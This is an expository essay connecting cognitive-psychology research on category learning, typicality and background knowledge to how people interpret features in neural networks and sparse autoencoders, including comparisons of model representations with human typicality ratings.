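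The finding is limited because two of the networks had learned to separate these same ten categories with straight boundaries, which favours prototypes, although the models also tied on raw pixels. The participants had also known cats and trucks since childhood, and the particular examples they remembered are unknown. The rock experiment is closer to learning an unfamiliar feature, because its participants started with little knowledge and learned from a few known examples. If people learn features in the same way, they will often judge a new input by whether it looks like a particular example they were shown, and the choice of examples will matter a good deal.

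In a third model, between these two, people keep several summaries per category. Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, built all three models into image classifiers and compared them with the same human judgments. In one network, several summaries per category gave an average error of 0.45, against 0.55 for one summary and 0.57 for stored examples. In the other network, the three errors were nearly equal. Two summaries would work very well for a viewer trying to understand a feature that responds to golden retrievers and teddy bears.

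### Why some categories are harder than others

Both models assume that people have already taken in the examples. In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins tested which categories people have trouble learning, in experiments that psychologists still use as a benchmark. They used eight objects, made by combining two shapes, two colours and two sizes, and put four of them in the category. There are 70 ways to choose four objects from eight, but many differ only in which attribute has which role, leaving six distinct types.

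| Type | An example of the category | Length of rule, Feldman | Shortest possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Triangles | 1 | 1 |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 4 | 4 |
| III | Small triangles and large white shapes | 6 | 4 |
| IV | Anything with at least two of: triangular, white, small | 6 | 5 |
| V | Triangles, but with the large black square in place of the large black triangle | 6 | 6 |
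| VI | Anything with none or exactly two of: square, black, large | 10 | 10 |

People learned Type I fastest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V at about the same speed, and Type VI slowest. Similarity alone can't explain this order. Type II puts black squares with white triangles, which differ in two of the three attributes even when they are the same size, yet people learned it faster than Type IV, whose members resemble one another much more.

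In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman proposed that difficulty depends on Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest logical formula that picks out the category. Length is the number of times attributes appear in the formula. "Black and large, or black and small" has a length of 4, but it means the same as "black", so its complexity is 1. "Black and square, or white and triangular" has no shorter equivalent, so its complexity is 4. Feldman's values for the six types were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the order of difficulty exactly.

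Six types are too few to establish a law, so Feldman tested 41, including every category of two to four members that can be formed from three or four two-valued attributes. Participants saw drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. They had 10 to 20 seconds, depending on the category, to study a screen showing all the possible amoebas, with the members of a "species" at the top and the rest at the bottom. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and said which belonged to the species.

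Accuracy fell as complexity rose. People also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the species, an effect that Feldman called parity. Complexity and parity together explained about half of the variance in accuracy. Parity should help people with features, since a feature is usually active on a small minority of inputs. However, the experiment tested memory, because participants judged only amoebas they had just seen, whereas in a prediction task people judge inputs they have not seen.

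### Corrections and rival measures

Feldman found the short formulas with an approximate method that sometimes missed the shortest one. Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, reports that 9 of the 41 values were too high. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013), give the true values for the six types, which are in the last column of the table. By these values, Type III is as simple as Type II, although people find it harder, and Types III, IV and V are no longer equally complex. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird add that parity alone accounted for almost 20% of the variance in Feldman's data, so complexity explained less than the headline figure.

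The values also depend on which logical words a formula may use, and there is no logical reason to prefer one set of words over another. Feldman allowed only "and", "or" and "not". Adding "either … or …, but not both" would shorten the rule for Type VI from ten terms to three, which would make the hardest type simpler than Type III, which still needs four.

Three later measures avoid the search for a shortest formula:

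- Feldman's own replacement, algebraic complexity, breaks a category down into simple regularities and counts those that involve more attributes as more complex. It explains about 50% of the variance in the data on amoebas.
- Vigo's measure depends on how much of a category survives when one attribute is switched in every member. *Triangles* stays the same if every black triangle turns white and every white one black. This explains about 42%.
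- Goodwin and Johnson-Laird count the separate possibilities a person has to keep in mind after merging those that differ only in an irrelevant attribute. A large black triangle and a small black triangle merge into "black triangle". Type I leaves one possibility and Type VI leaves four, because no two of its members differ in a single attribute. This explains about 57%.

The differences are modest, and the measure's inventors reported the last figure themselves. By all the measures, people find a category easier to learn when its members share a simple regularity, but no measure explains more than three-fifths of the variance.

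The measures leave out some of the ideas people use to describe rules. In an experiment that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird describe, participants worked out which positions of three switches turned on a light, and then explained the rule in words. Only 2% of their descriptions were the shortest logical formula. Most listed alternatives, and many used ideas that the logic lacks, such as number or sameness. One rule that every theory ranks as difficult was easy, because people could say that the light comes on when the switches are "all on or all off". A learned feature with a complicated logical definition may also be easy to understand if someone finds the right phrase for it.

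### Complexity depends on the attributes

So far we have assumed that people see the objects in terms of shape, colour and size. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, repeated the test of the six types with 288 students, using patches of colour that varied in hue, brightness and saturation. People find it hard to attend to one of these and ignore the others. From easiest to hardest, the order was now I, IV, III, V, II, VI. Type II moved from second easiest to second hardest, although its logical formula was the same.

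The likely reason is that people can attend to some attributes separately but not others. A learner shown black squares and white triangles can ignore size and concentrate on the other two attributes. Brightness is hard to ignore in patches of colour, so people fall back on overall similarity. That favours Type IV, in which every member has most of the same attributes, as in everyday categories held together by family resemblance.

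The advantage of either-or categories like Type II can disappear even when people can tell the attributes apart. In *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning* (Kurtz, 2005), people learned Types II and IV equally well from squares with subtle differences in border, texture and pattern, with 71% and 72% correct during training. With five attributes instead of three, the either-or group got 73% right and the family-resemblance group 68%, which is not a reliable difference. When Kurtz removed the borderline members from the family-resemblance category, that group got 81% right, but these learners also saw each item twice as often, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

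*Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* tested the six types online and also found that people learned Types II and IV at about the same rate. However, 73% of people mastered Type II completely, compared with 56% for Type IV. This makes sense because Type II follows a logical rule, which a person either finds or doesn't, while someone can do fairly well on a family-resemblance category like Type IV without ever getting it exactly right.

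Either-or rules can be especially hard to notice when their parts don't appear together. In *Learning Type I and Type II regularities between multiple sequentially presented stimulus categories* (2025), people sorted items in sequences of three, where an either-or rule determined the third item's category from the first two. They did no better than people who saw sequences without any rule. A language-model feature whose activity depends on an either-or relation between distant words might be hard to recognise for the same reason.

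### Polysemantic units as either-or categories

A polysemantic unit, such as the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, is an either-or category in the everyday sense. Its Boolean complexity depends on which attributes we start with. If "cat face" and "car front" count as attributes, the rule is "cat face or car front", which has length 2. If a viewer has to build these up from parts, the rule might be "eyes, whiskers and fur, or headlights, grille and windscreen", which has length 6. If the neuron responds to a layout that cat faces and car fronts share, a viewer who notices the layout can use a rule of length 1.

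The last case shows that a unit can be polysemantic for people without being complicated for the network. The attributes in a network's internal states may differ from the ones people see, just as a colour chart separates hue and brightness, which people don't perceive separately. Anyone who calls a feature complex should therefore state which attributes they are assuming.

The cat-and-car neuron also differs from Type II in that a person can learn each half separately, which should make it easier. A cat face activates the neuron whatever else is in the picture. In Type II, no single attribute helps predict membership, because half of the squares and half of the black objects belong. The neuron that responds to four kinds of text, including academic citations and Korean, has more kinds of input to learn, but each is familiar. The main difficulty with such units is probably finding all the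 kinds of input rather than learning them.

If this is right, it should help to present each kind separately. *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle* (2017) describes an experiment in which people learned broad categories of rocks. People learned best by practising the broad category directly when its rocks looked alike, but did better if they also learned the subtypes when the rocks looked very different. A page that sorted a polysemantic unit's examples into labelled groups, such as cats and cars, would apply the same method.

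### Generalising from a few chosen examples

A short rule that fits the examples may still be wrong about new cases, because several rules usually fit, as "golden retrievers" and "dogs" both fit a page of retrievers. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, treat the choice between such hypotheses as a problem in probability. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after seeing some examples is:

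$$P(h \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(h) \, P(\text{examples} \mid h)$$

The first term on the right is how plausible the hypothesis was before the learner saw the examples. In the model by Goodman and colleagues, it falls roughly exponentially with the length of the rule, so simple categories start out more plausible. The second term is how probable the examples would be if the hypothesis were true. In their model, it is the same for every rule that fits all the examples and lower for rules that get some wrong. Seeing more golden retrievers would therefore never help a learner decide between "golden retrievers" and "dogs".

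Joshua Tenenbaum had already proposed a different second term in the late 1990s, for examples that come at random from the category itself. If a category has $|h|$ members, each one has a probability of $1/|h|$ of being picked, so for $n$ examples that all fit:

$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

According to the size principle, each example that fits both a smaller and a larger category makes the smaller one more probable. If every example is a golden retriever, the category is probably "golden retrievers" rather than "dogs", because dogs picked at random would be unlikely to all be golden retrievers.

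Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of dogs, 10 of them golden retrievers. Before seeing any examples, a viewer thinks there is a 90% chance that a feature responds to all dogs and a 10% chance that it responds only to golden retrievers. One random example, a golden retriever, raises the 10% to 53%. Three random examples, all golden retrievers, raise it to 99%.

Fei Xu and Tenenbaum tested the idea on word learning in 2007. They taught adults and preschool children new words by pointing to one object or to three, then asked which other objects the word applied to. People often extended a word to other dogs after seeing one Dalmatian, but mostly limited it to Dalmatians after seeing three. In a related study, they varied who picked the examples. Learners read the word more narrowly when a teacher who knew its meaning had picked all three examples than when the learners had picked two of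 the three themselves. The learners' own picks were not a random sample of the things the word applied to, so the fact that all three examples were of one kind was only weak evidence that the word was limited to that kind.

In 2011 John Spencer and colleagues disputed the main result. They reported that the narrowing disappeared when people saw the three objects one after another, and argued that it came from comparing objects side by side. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank then ran 12 experiments with 600 people, published in 2018, and reproduced both the original findings and Spencer's. They concluded that the narrowing depends on whether people judge from single objects before or after they judge from sets of three, not on whether the objects appear together. The effect seems to be real, but people's sense of what the experimenter means by the examples may contribute to it as much as any calculation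 of chances. A feature's examples normally appear all at once, and both sides found the effect when objects were shown that way.

The size principle assumes that examples are drawn at random, but top-activating examples are selected for how strongly the feature responds to them. Suppose a feature responds to all dogs but most strongly to golden retrievers. Three random examples would all be golden retrievers only once in a thousand times, but the top three always will be. A viewer who treats them as a random sample will become almost certain, wrongly, that the feature responds only to golden retrievers.

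A careful viewer would ask how often a feature for dogs in general is strongest on golden retrievers. If this happens one time in five, a page of retrievers raises the probability of the narrow reading, that the feature is for golden retrievers, only from 10% to 36%. More retrievers don't raise it further, because a general dog feature that is strongest on retrievers would also fill the page with them.

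| Golden retrievers on the page | Probability of "only golden retrievers" if the examples are random | The same if they are the top examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 36% |
| 3 | 99% | 36% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 36% |

A longer page of top examples can therefore make a viewer more confident without giving better evidence. The experiments on words suggest that people can allow for how someone chose the examples, at least in simple cases, so it may help to tell viewers that they are looking at extremes.

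Changing the examples on the page should help more than adding a warning. A single poodle from the lower end of the feature's range, marked as active, would rule out "only golden retrievers", and an inactive yellow Labrador would rule out "all dogs".

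## Background knowledge and why some groupings make sense

The models of learning described so far start from a list of attributes, such as shape and colour, and explain how people use it but not where it comes from. In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that the list comes from background knowledge, which also makes some groupings seem sensible and others arbitrary. Their paper is the main source of the theory view.

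### The argument against similarity alone

Shared attributes can explain why a category's members belong together only if something determines which attributes matter, and how much. On the usual account, the members belong together because they are similar, and they are similar because they share attributes. Murphy and Medin objected that any two things share endlessly many attributes. Plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, and less than 10,001 kilograms, and neither can hear well. They also differ in endlessly many ways, so counting attributes alone can't show how similar they are.

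A well-known formula by the psychologist Amos Tversky shows the gap:

$$\text{sim}(a, b) = f(A \cap B) - f(A - B) - f(B - A)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the attributes of two things, and $f$ adds up the importance of the attributes in a set. Shared attributes raise the similarity, and attributes that only one thing has lower it. For example, a golden retriever and a teddy bear are both golden, fluffy and dark-nosed, but only the dog is alive and barks, and only the bear has stuffing. If every attribute has an importance of 1, their similarity is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. Doubling the importance of the three shared attributes raises it to 3, while doubling the importance of the other three instead lowers it to −3. The formula doesn't determine which weighting is right.

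Murphy and Medin argued that people use their knowledge of causes and purposes to select which attributes matter. Someone who knows how dogs and toys come into being will give a lot of weight to whether something is alive. People also use this knowledge to connect attributes. For example, wings explain flying, and flying explains how a bird can live on a cliff. Murphy and Medin used "theory" to mean any such set of beliefs, however rough.

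People can use this knowledge to classify something that matches no stored list of attributes. If a party guest jumps into the pool fully dressed, the others may conclude that the guest is drunk, although few people would list jumping into pools as an attribute of drunkenness. They choose the category that best explains what they saw, much as a doctor looks for the disease that explains a patient's symptoms.

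### Similarity changes with the context

If knowledge selects the attributes, the same two attributes should seem more alike in one context than in another. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, tested this with 46 students and 16 sets of three adjectives. Each set appeared with three different nouns, but each student saw it with only one of them and chose the most similar pair. One set was white, gray and black:

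| Noun | White and gray most similar | Gray and black most similar |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | 73% | 27% |
| Clouds | 43% | 57% |
| Bears | 23% | 77% |

Medin and Shoben gave a causal explanation for the cloud result, that gray and black clouds both come with storms while white ones don't. Gray and white hair presumably go together because both come with age. The clouds are the best-known part of this example, but they are weak evidence by themselves because only about 15 students judged each noun, and those who judged clouds were almost evenly split. The overall pattern is more convincing because in 13 of the 16 sets, the share of students choosing a given pair changed by at least 20 percentage points from one noun to another.

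In another experiment, 25 students rated how typical combinations were, such as how typical wooden spoons are of large spoons. Large wooden spoons scored 7.1 on average and large metal ones 4.7, while small wooden spoons scored 2.4 and small metal ones 7.4. If people judged size and material separately, the same material would be more typical at both sizes. Judgments for 19 of the 20 nouns broke this rule. People know that wooden spoons are for stirring pots and that metal ones are also for eating, so they can infer something about a spoon's size from its material.

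An attribute can also matter more to one category than to another even when it is equally common in both. Medin and Shoben found that people consider being curved more important for boomerangs than for bananas. A straight banana is still edible, but a boomerang needs its curve to work.

These results complicate measuring how alike a feature's examples are. Two people may see the same photographs and weigh the attributes differently because they have different ideas of what the feature is about. One person's weights may also change once someone suggests a description.

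### How knowledge speeds up learning

Knowledge also affects how quickly people learn a new category. Murphy and Allopenna (1994), in *The Locus of Knowledge Effects in Concept-Learning*, compared categories with meaningless attributes, categories with meaningful but unrelated attributes, and categories whose attributes fitted together given common knowledge. People learned the last kind best and the other two about equally well. In a further experiment, attributes from a single domain were no easier to learn than unrelated ones unless something else connected them. So a feature that responds to wheels, beaks and Arabic script would be hard to learn as a single category, even though each part is easy to recognise.

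Even a little knowledge connecting a category's members can help people learn it. In *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way in Category Learning*, Kaplan and Murphy (1997) taught 24 people categories with six members each, such as kinds of vehicle. Most of the attributes, like the number of doors and the material of the seat covers, were unrelated to one another. Each vehicle also had one unique attribute that hinted at a theme. The hints in one category all suggested a tropical vehicle ("made in Africa", "drives in jungles", "used on safari"), and those in the other all suggested an arctic one. Since each vehicle gave only one hint, people had to compare several to discover the theme. They learned these categories in an average of 4.1 rounds of practice, while other participants, whose categories each mixed the two themes, needed 9.7.

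Every group was given hints, so some of that difference may come from the mixed hints misleading people. However, *Category Learning With Minimal Prior Knowledge* (Kaplan and Murphy, 2000) again found, in five later experiments, that one relevant attribute per member, among five irrelevant ones, was enough to help.

A page of top-activating examples often resembles the vehicle task. Each passage contains many details unrelated to the feature, and perhaps one that is relevant. Viewers who already know of a suitable theme should find it quickly, but others may have to memorise the passages one by one.

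### Categories made for a goal

The members of some categories have almost nothing in common except a purpose. Besides the diet foods mentioned earlier, *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) gives the example of things to take from one's home during a fire, which include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. A dog has much more in common with other mammals than with a stereo, so the group looks like a category only when someone mentions the fire.

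Barsalou wanted to know whether such categories have typical members, as fruit and furniture do. In one experiment, 12 students read short stories about people with a goal, such as a man in Las Vegas trying to escape the Mafia, and ranked six options from the best example of the category to the worst. Agreement between the rankings averaged 0.87, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. That average included clear non-members, such as staying in Las Vegas, which are easy to rank last. Among clear members alone, agreement was 0.54.

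A later experiment compared nine goal-based or otherwise unusual categories with nine ordinary ones. People agreed about typicality to about the same degree for both kinds. When they rated the members, agreement was 0.56 for the unusual categories and 0.50 for the ordinary ones, and when they ranked them it was 0.54 and 0.57. But people varied more in which members they thought of for the unusual categories. When twenty students each named the first four members that came to mind, their 80 answers per category included an average of 37 different items for the unusual categories and 20 for the ordinary ones.

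People who know the purpose of an unfamiliar category can therefore judge its members about as consistently as those of a familiar one. Inferring the purpose from the members should be harder, because nobody has a stored link from *stereo* to *things to save from a fire*. People who look at a feature's top-activating examples have to make this inference. A feature that seems to respond to a random mixture might make sense immediately if someone told them what the mixture is for.

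### Does category membership depend on similarity?

Supporters of the theory view also looked for cases in which people put an object in one category although it seems more similar to another. The psychologist Lance Rips reported several in 1989. In one study, people imagined an object halfway between two categories, such as a disc sized between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza. According to Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, 63% of answers put such objects in the more variable category, like pizza, but 69% called them more similar to members of the fixed one, like the quarter. Judgments of typicality were nearly even, with 54% favouring the fixed category. Rips's explanation was that people know governments fix the size of coins, while cooks can make a pizza any size.

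Hampton replied that this doesn't require a theory. A person might compare the disc with a typical quarter and a typical pizza, but demand a closer match for the quarter. People can learn how strict to be from the examples they see. In a 1984 experiment by Lisbeth Fried and Keith Holyoak, people learned to recognise the work of two abstract painters, one of whom produced more varied work. When a new picture was equally different from each painter's typical work, people tended to assign it to the more varied painter, although they had no theory of why the painters differed. Other researchers found Rips's effect only when people thought aloud as they decided.

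Another of Rips's studies is harder to explain this way. People read about a bird-like creature that came to look like an insect after exposure to hazardous chemicals. They judged the changed creature more similar to an insect but slightly more likely to be a bird. When the creature instead changed naturally as it matured, like a caterpillar becoming a butterfly, they judged the young form more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. The cause of the change seemed to affect what they thought the creature was.

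However, the same people had answered questions about similarity, typicality and membership in turn, which may have suggested to them that the answers should differ. *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization* (Hampton, 2000) reports three experiments, conducted with Zachary Estes, that tested this. When separate groups judged typicality and membership, the two judgments no longer differed, and most people said the creature had become an insect. When the same people judged both, the difference returned, but answers about membership were split almost evenly. Hampton also told participants about an animal born to two zebras that looked and behaved like a brown horse because of a special diet. Only a third said it was really a zebra.

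These cases are all strange, so Hampton also reanalysed judgments that other researchers had collected about 18 ordinary categories, such as sport and fish. Typicality predicted membership well, with a few systematic exceptions. People accepted unfamiliar animals like lampreys more readily than typicality ratings suggested, and less readily accepted things merely associated with a category, such as orange juice with fruit. Technical knowledge also affected judgments about animals, but not about artificial objects. This fits the idea that people use a theory where they have learned one, as in school biology, and otherwise rely on resemblance.

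In Hampton's account, similarity can include hidden attributes like parentage and function, so the dispute is narrower than it first appears. Murphy and Medin's original question remains partly open, because something still has to determine how much each attribute counts. Experience can partly determine this, as it did with the painters. Hampton adds that people defer to experts when a lot depends on the answer, such as whether a banknote is genuine, but seldom do otherwise.

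Another objection, a philosophical one, is that Murphy and Medin's idea of coherence combines several separate questions: what makes a concept useful, what makes it refer to certain things, what unites a set of objects into a single category, and how concepts combine. A theory may be little help in answering some of them. Separating these questions is useful when considering features, because background knowledge doesn't affect which inputs activate a feature. It can at most explain why people find those inputs easy or hard to learn as a group.

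In the zebra study, participants knew the animal's parentage, which determines its species, but most still went by its appearance. This suggests that explaining a feature may change people's predictions less than one would hope, because they may keep judging new inputs by whether they look like the examples.

### Features described by what they do

A language model might have a feature whose top examples come from a report on boxing, an appeal for cancer research and a story about a couple's divorce. These passages have no obvious topic in common. But if each one stops just where "fight" would be a natural next word, and the feature makes the model more likely to produce that word, then the grouping makes sense, just as grouping the dog with the stereo does once someone mentions the fire.

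Liu and Deng developed a way to find such effects from the model's weights, without collecting any examples. A language model stores one list of numbers for each token it can read and one for each token it can produce. We can call these lists $u_w$ and $v_w$ for a token $w$. If $e_i$ is feature $i$'s row in the encoder and $d_i$ is its direction, then in simplified notation:

$$\text{read}_i(w) = e_i \cdot u_w, \qquad \text{write}_i(w) = N(d_i) \cdot v_w$$

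The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and $N$ is the rescaling the model applies before it produces an output. A high read score means the token tends to activate the feature, and a high write score means the feature makes the model more likely to produce the token. The ten tokens with the highest write scores serve as a description of the feature. For one feature in the model Gemma-2-9B, they include "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

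Only some features have such a clear effect on words. Liu and Deng looked for features whose top ten tokens were similar both in spelling and in the model's own representation, and whose effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24% of the features in the smaller of two Gemma models passed, and 26% in the larger. These figures depend on cutoffs they chose after looking at features by hand, so how the share changes from layer to layer is more informative than its size. The spelling test also counts against a feature that promotes "fight", "battle" and "combat", though a person would easily see these words as a group.

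To check that the write scores reflect real effects, they set each feature that had passed to zero on the input that activated it most, and measured how much the score of its top token changed. They compared this with the change after removing another feature that affected the model's state equally strongly but had no clear group of tokens. Removing the feature that had passed caused the larger change in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. This is good evidence that the descriptions are right about what the features do when they are most active. Their effects on ordinary inputs, where activation is lower, could be much smaller.

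Other features affect how a language model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, choose which positions to draw from. Each position has a query and a key, and a head moves more information to a position from those whose keys better match its query. A feature can change either one. Liu and Deng paired features that their method had selected for a strong effect on queries with comparison features. In the typical pair, removing the selected feature changed attention at least 43 times as much as removing the comparison feature. For features selected for their effect on keys, it changed attention at least 9 times as much.

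On the theory view, a description of this kind should help people who know how attention works and mean little to anyone else. For example, a feature that directs attention from a pronoun back to a name might have examples on every topic. An engineer could see at once what these examples have in common, but they might look unrelated to another reader.

Knowing what a feature does may not be enough to predict when it is active. A feature's effect does not determine what activates it, whereas the purpose of saving valuables determines what belongs in the fire category. The "fight" feature might be inactive on a political speech where that word would fit. Liu and Deng tested their descriptions on models, so we would need an experiment to find out whether such descriptions improve people's predictions.

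### Reasons for arbitrary groupings

Murphy and Medin argue that any two things share endlessly many attributes. If so, a person looking for a connection will usually find one, which is a problem for anyone interpreting features. A golden retriever and a teddy bear both comfort children. With a sofa added, all three are things in a family home, and with a lawnmower added, all four are things a family might own. Each explanation sounds reasonable, and someone who saw only the final list might never suspect that it was arbitrary.

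A theme can also make people pay less attention to the examples. In one of Murphy and Allopenna's experiments, some attributes occurred more often than others, but people who had learned categories with connected attributes did not rate the frequent ones as more typical. They seemed to have learned the theme and lost track of how often each attribute appeared. A viewer who has settled on "things that comfort children" might fail to notice that nine of the ten examples are dogs.

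A plausible explanation is weaker evidence that a feature is coherent if people often find explanations for arbitrary groupings too. Suppose half of all features are coherent, and a person finds an explanation for 80% of those. If the person also finds one for 14% of arbitrary groupings, an explanation raises the probability that a feature is coherent from 50% to 85%. If the person finds one for 60% of arbitrary groupings, the probability rises only to 57%.

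The 14% rate is for random sentences in the experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose annotators were free to find nothing. Someone who has to write a description for every feature has a stronger reason to find something, so the rate could well be higher in practice.

Larger tests with random features have used language models as judges. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models of several sizes and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model described each feature from its examples, then used that description to judge which tokens activate the feature. For the largest model, the trained and random versions had very similar scores. In a control where each token got a new random representation every time the token occurred, scores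 fell almost to chance.

These descriptions captured real patterns, since they predicted activations. Features from the random networks were mostly active on one token or a few, which made them easy to describe correctly. The patterns came from the text, which keeps some of its structure even after passing through an untrained network. A description can therefore be accurate about a feature's inputs without being evidence that training produced the feature.

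Using random weights in the autoencoder gives a similar result. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the encoder or the feature directions at random values, or kept the directions close to a random starting point. On a similar automated test of descriptions, these autoencoders scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, though their reconstructions captured 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can evidently perform well by common measures without finding most of the features in the data.

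Testing whether people invent explanations requires a different control, in which the examples on a page come from many unrelated features. Participants would see these shuffled pages mixed with real ones, without knowing which were which, explain each page, and then pick out further examples from the same source. No explanation of a shuffled page should help them do better than chance, so the experiment would measure how often people find a reason for an arbitrary grouping and how sure of it they are.

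## Comparisons of model representations with human categories

Some studies compare a network's internal states with human judgments without asking anyone to interpret a feature. Their results are relevant to two of the earlier predictions. If a network's internal state for *bird* is closer to its state for *robin* than to its state for *penguin*, its features may have the typical members that people expect. If many features correspond to categories about as general as *dog* or *chair*, people should find those features easy to name.

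### Typicality in images

The first encouraging results came from image classifiers. A classifier gives each photograph a score for each of its categories, such as *banana* or *teapot*. In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues reported that this score could serve as a measure of people's judgments of how typical the photograph is of the category. A comparison of 42 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also showed that the networks' typicality measures broadly matched people's judgments.

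The class score is a flawed measure, however. *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (2021) examined two other ImageNet networks and found that photographs with the same score could look very different. Changes too small for a person to see can also alter a photograph's score drastically. The distance between a photograph and a prototype of its category worked better, and photographs looked less typical as that distance grew.

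*The challenge of representation learning* (2023) found that vision models that were more accurate at classifying were no better at predicting people's judgments of perceptual similarity. It tested the models on several sets of human judgments, including typicality ratings for 7,500 pairs of a photograph and a label. The ratings came from 902 people, who picked the most and least typical photographs for each label.

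### Typicality in language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares the internal states of language models with human ratings from early experiments on everyday categories. It combines two sets of typicality ratings from Rosch with one from McCloskey and Glucksberg, for a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories. The comparison covers more than 40 models, most of which have between 300 million and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

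Shani and colleagues first tested whether the models separate the human categories from one another. They put each word into the sentence "This is a ___" and recorded the model's internal state at that word. An algorithm then grouped words with similar states, making as many groups as there were human categories. They scored how well the groups matched the human categories, from about 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect match). Each model scored about 0.55 at its best layer. Choosing the layer that best matched the human categories inflates the score a little, but the agreement is far above chance.

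The second test was about typicality. Similarity between two internal states $a$ and $b$ was the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a model represents typicality as people do, *robin* should be closer to *bird* than *penguin* is. Shani and colleagues ranked the items by their similarity to the category name and compared the ranking with people's ratings. The table shows correlations for some of the models at the input layer, where each word has the same list of numbers in every sentence.

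| Model | Parameters | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 63 million | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | n/a | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT large | 340 million | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

*Correlation between similarity to the category's name and human typicality ratings, from Shani and colleagues.*

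The first three models are small or old. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, Word2Vec is a method from 2013 that represents each word based on the words that appear near it, and BERT learned to fill in missing words. Gemma and Llama are modern models that generate text one token at a time, and their correlations are weak. The first column is the least reliable because it has only 48 items, so a correlation of 0.28 could easily be due to chance.

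Using a later layer didn't help. The correlations for CLIP and BERT fell to 0.15 or less at the layers that separated the categories best. Even a layer that separates birds from furniture well can evidently rank the birds poorly.

Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress categories more efficiently than people do. They gave each grouping a penalty for dividing the items finely and another for the spread of the model's internal states within a group. The algorithm's groups had lower total penalties than the human categories. But the algorithm chooses groups to minimise this kind of spread, and people did not form categories such as *fruit* and *furniture* for that purpose. This gave the algorithm's groups a built-in advantage, so the result provides little evidence about how people form categories.

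### Typicality in sets of features

Sparse autoencoders are meant to make a model's internal states easier to understand, so their features might match human categories better than the states do. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, using the same human data and eight language models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

They replaced the cosine with a measure of how many active features two words share. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active on each word, the measure is:

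$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For example, if *robin* activates 60 features and *bird* activates 50, and they share 30, then 80 different features are active in all and the overlap is 30/80, or 0.375.

The features separated the categories about as well as the internal states in some models and worse in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best score fell from 0.43 with internal states to 0.30 with features. In the largest Gemma model, it rose from 0.40 to 0.44, though 0.44 was the best result from six autoencoders. At the input layer, Bolik and colleagues found very little agreement, with scores of 0.06 to 0.12 for the internal states. Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45 for that layer, but no model in their detailed results scores above 0.29. The claim that models recover human categories is therefore much better supported for later layers, where the model has processed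 the word in a sentence.

The features predicted human typicality ratings no better than the models' internal states did. Within most categories, the correlation between feature overlap and human ratings was close to zero, sometimes slightly positive or slightly negative. This held across models, layers and types of autoencoder. The rankings from feature overlap agreed much more closely with the rankings from the models' internal states than with the human ratings.

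The overlap measure may be partly to blame. It ignores how strongly each feature is active, although typicality is a matter of degree. It also gives every feature equal weight, whether it responds to short nouns or to wings. Rosch and Mervis's family-resemblance score gives more weight to attributes that many members of a category share. Calculating it with features in place of attributes would test whether a model's typical birds are the ones that share the most features with other birds.

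### Why the results for images and language differ

The easiest explanation to rule out is that the models are too small. Llama 3.1 has about 200 times as many parameters as BERT large, but its correlations are lower on all three sets of ratings. Bolik and colleagues found correlations near zero in both their smallest and largest models. Neither group could test the leading commercial models, because their internal states are not public, but nothing in the results suggests that more parameters would help.

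The effect of learning from images is harder to assess. CLIP learned from images and has the highest correlation in the table, which suggests that images help. But Word2Vec learned only from text and did better than CLIP on the two larger sets of ratings, so images can't be necessary, at least for correlations of this size.

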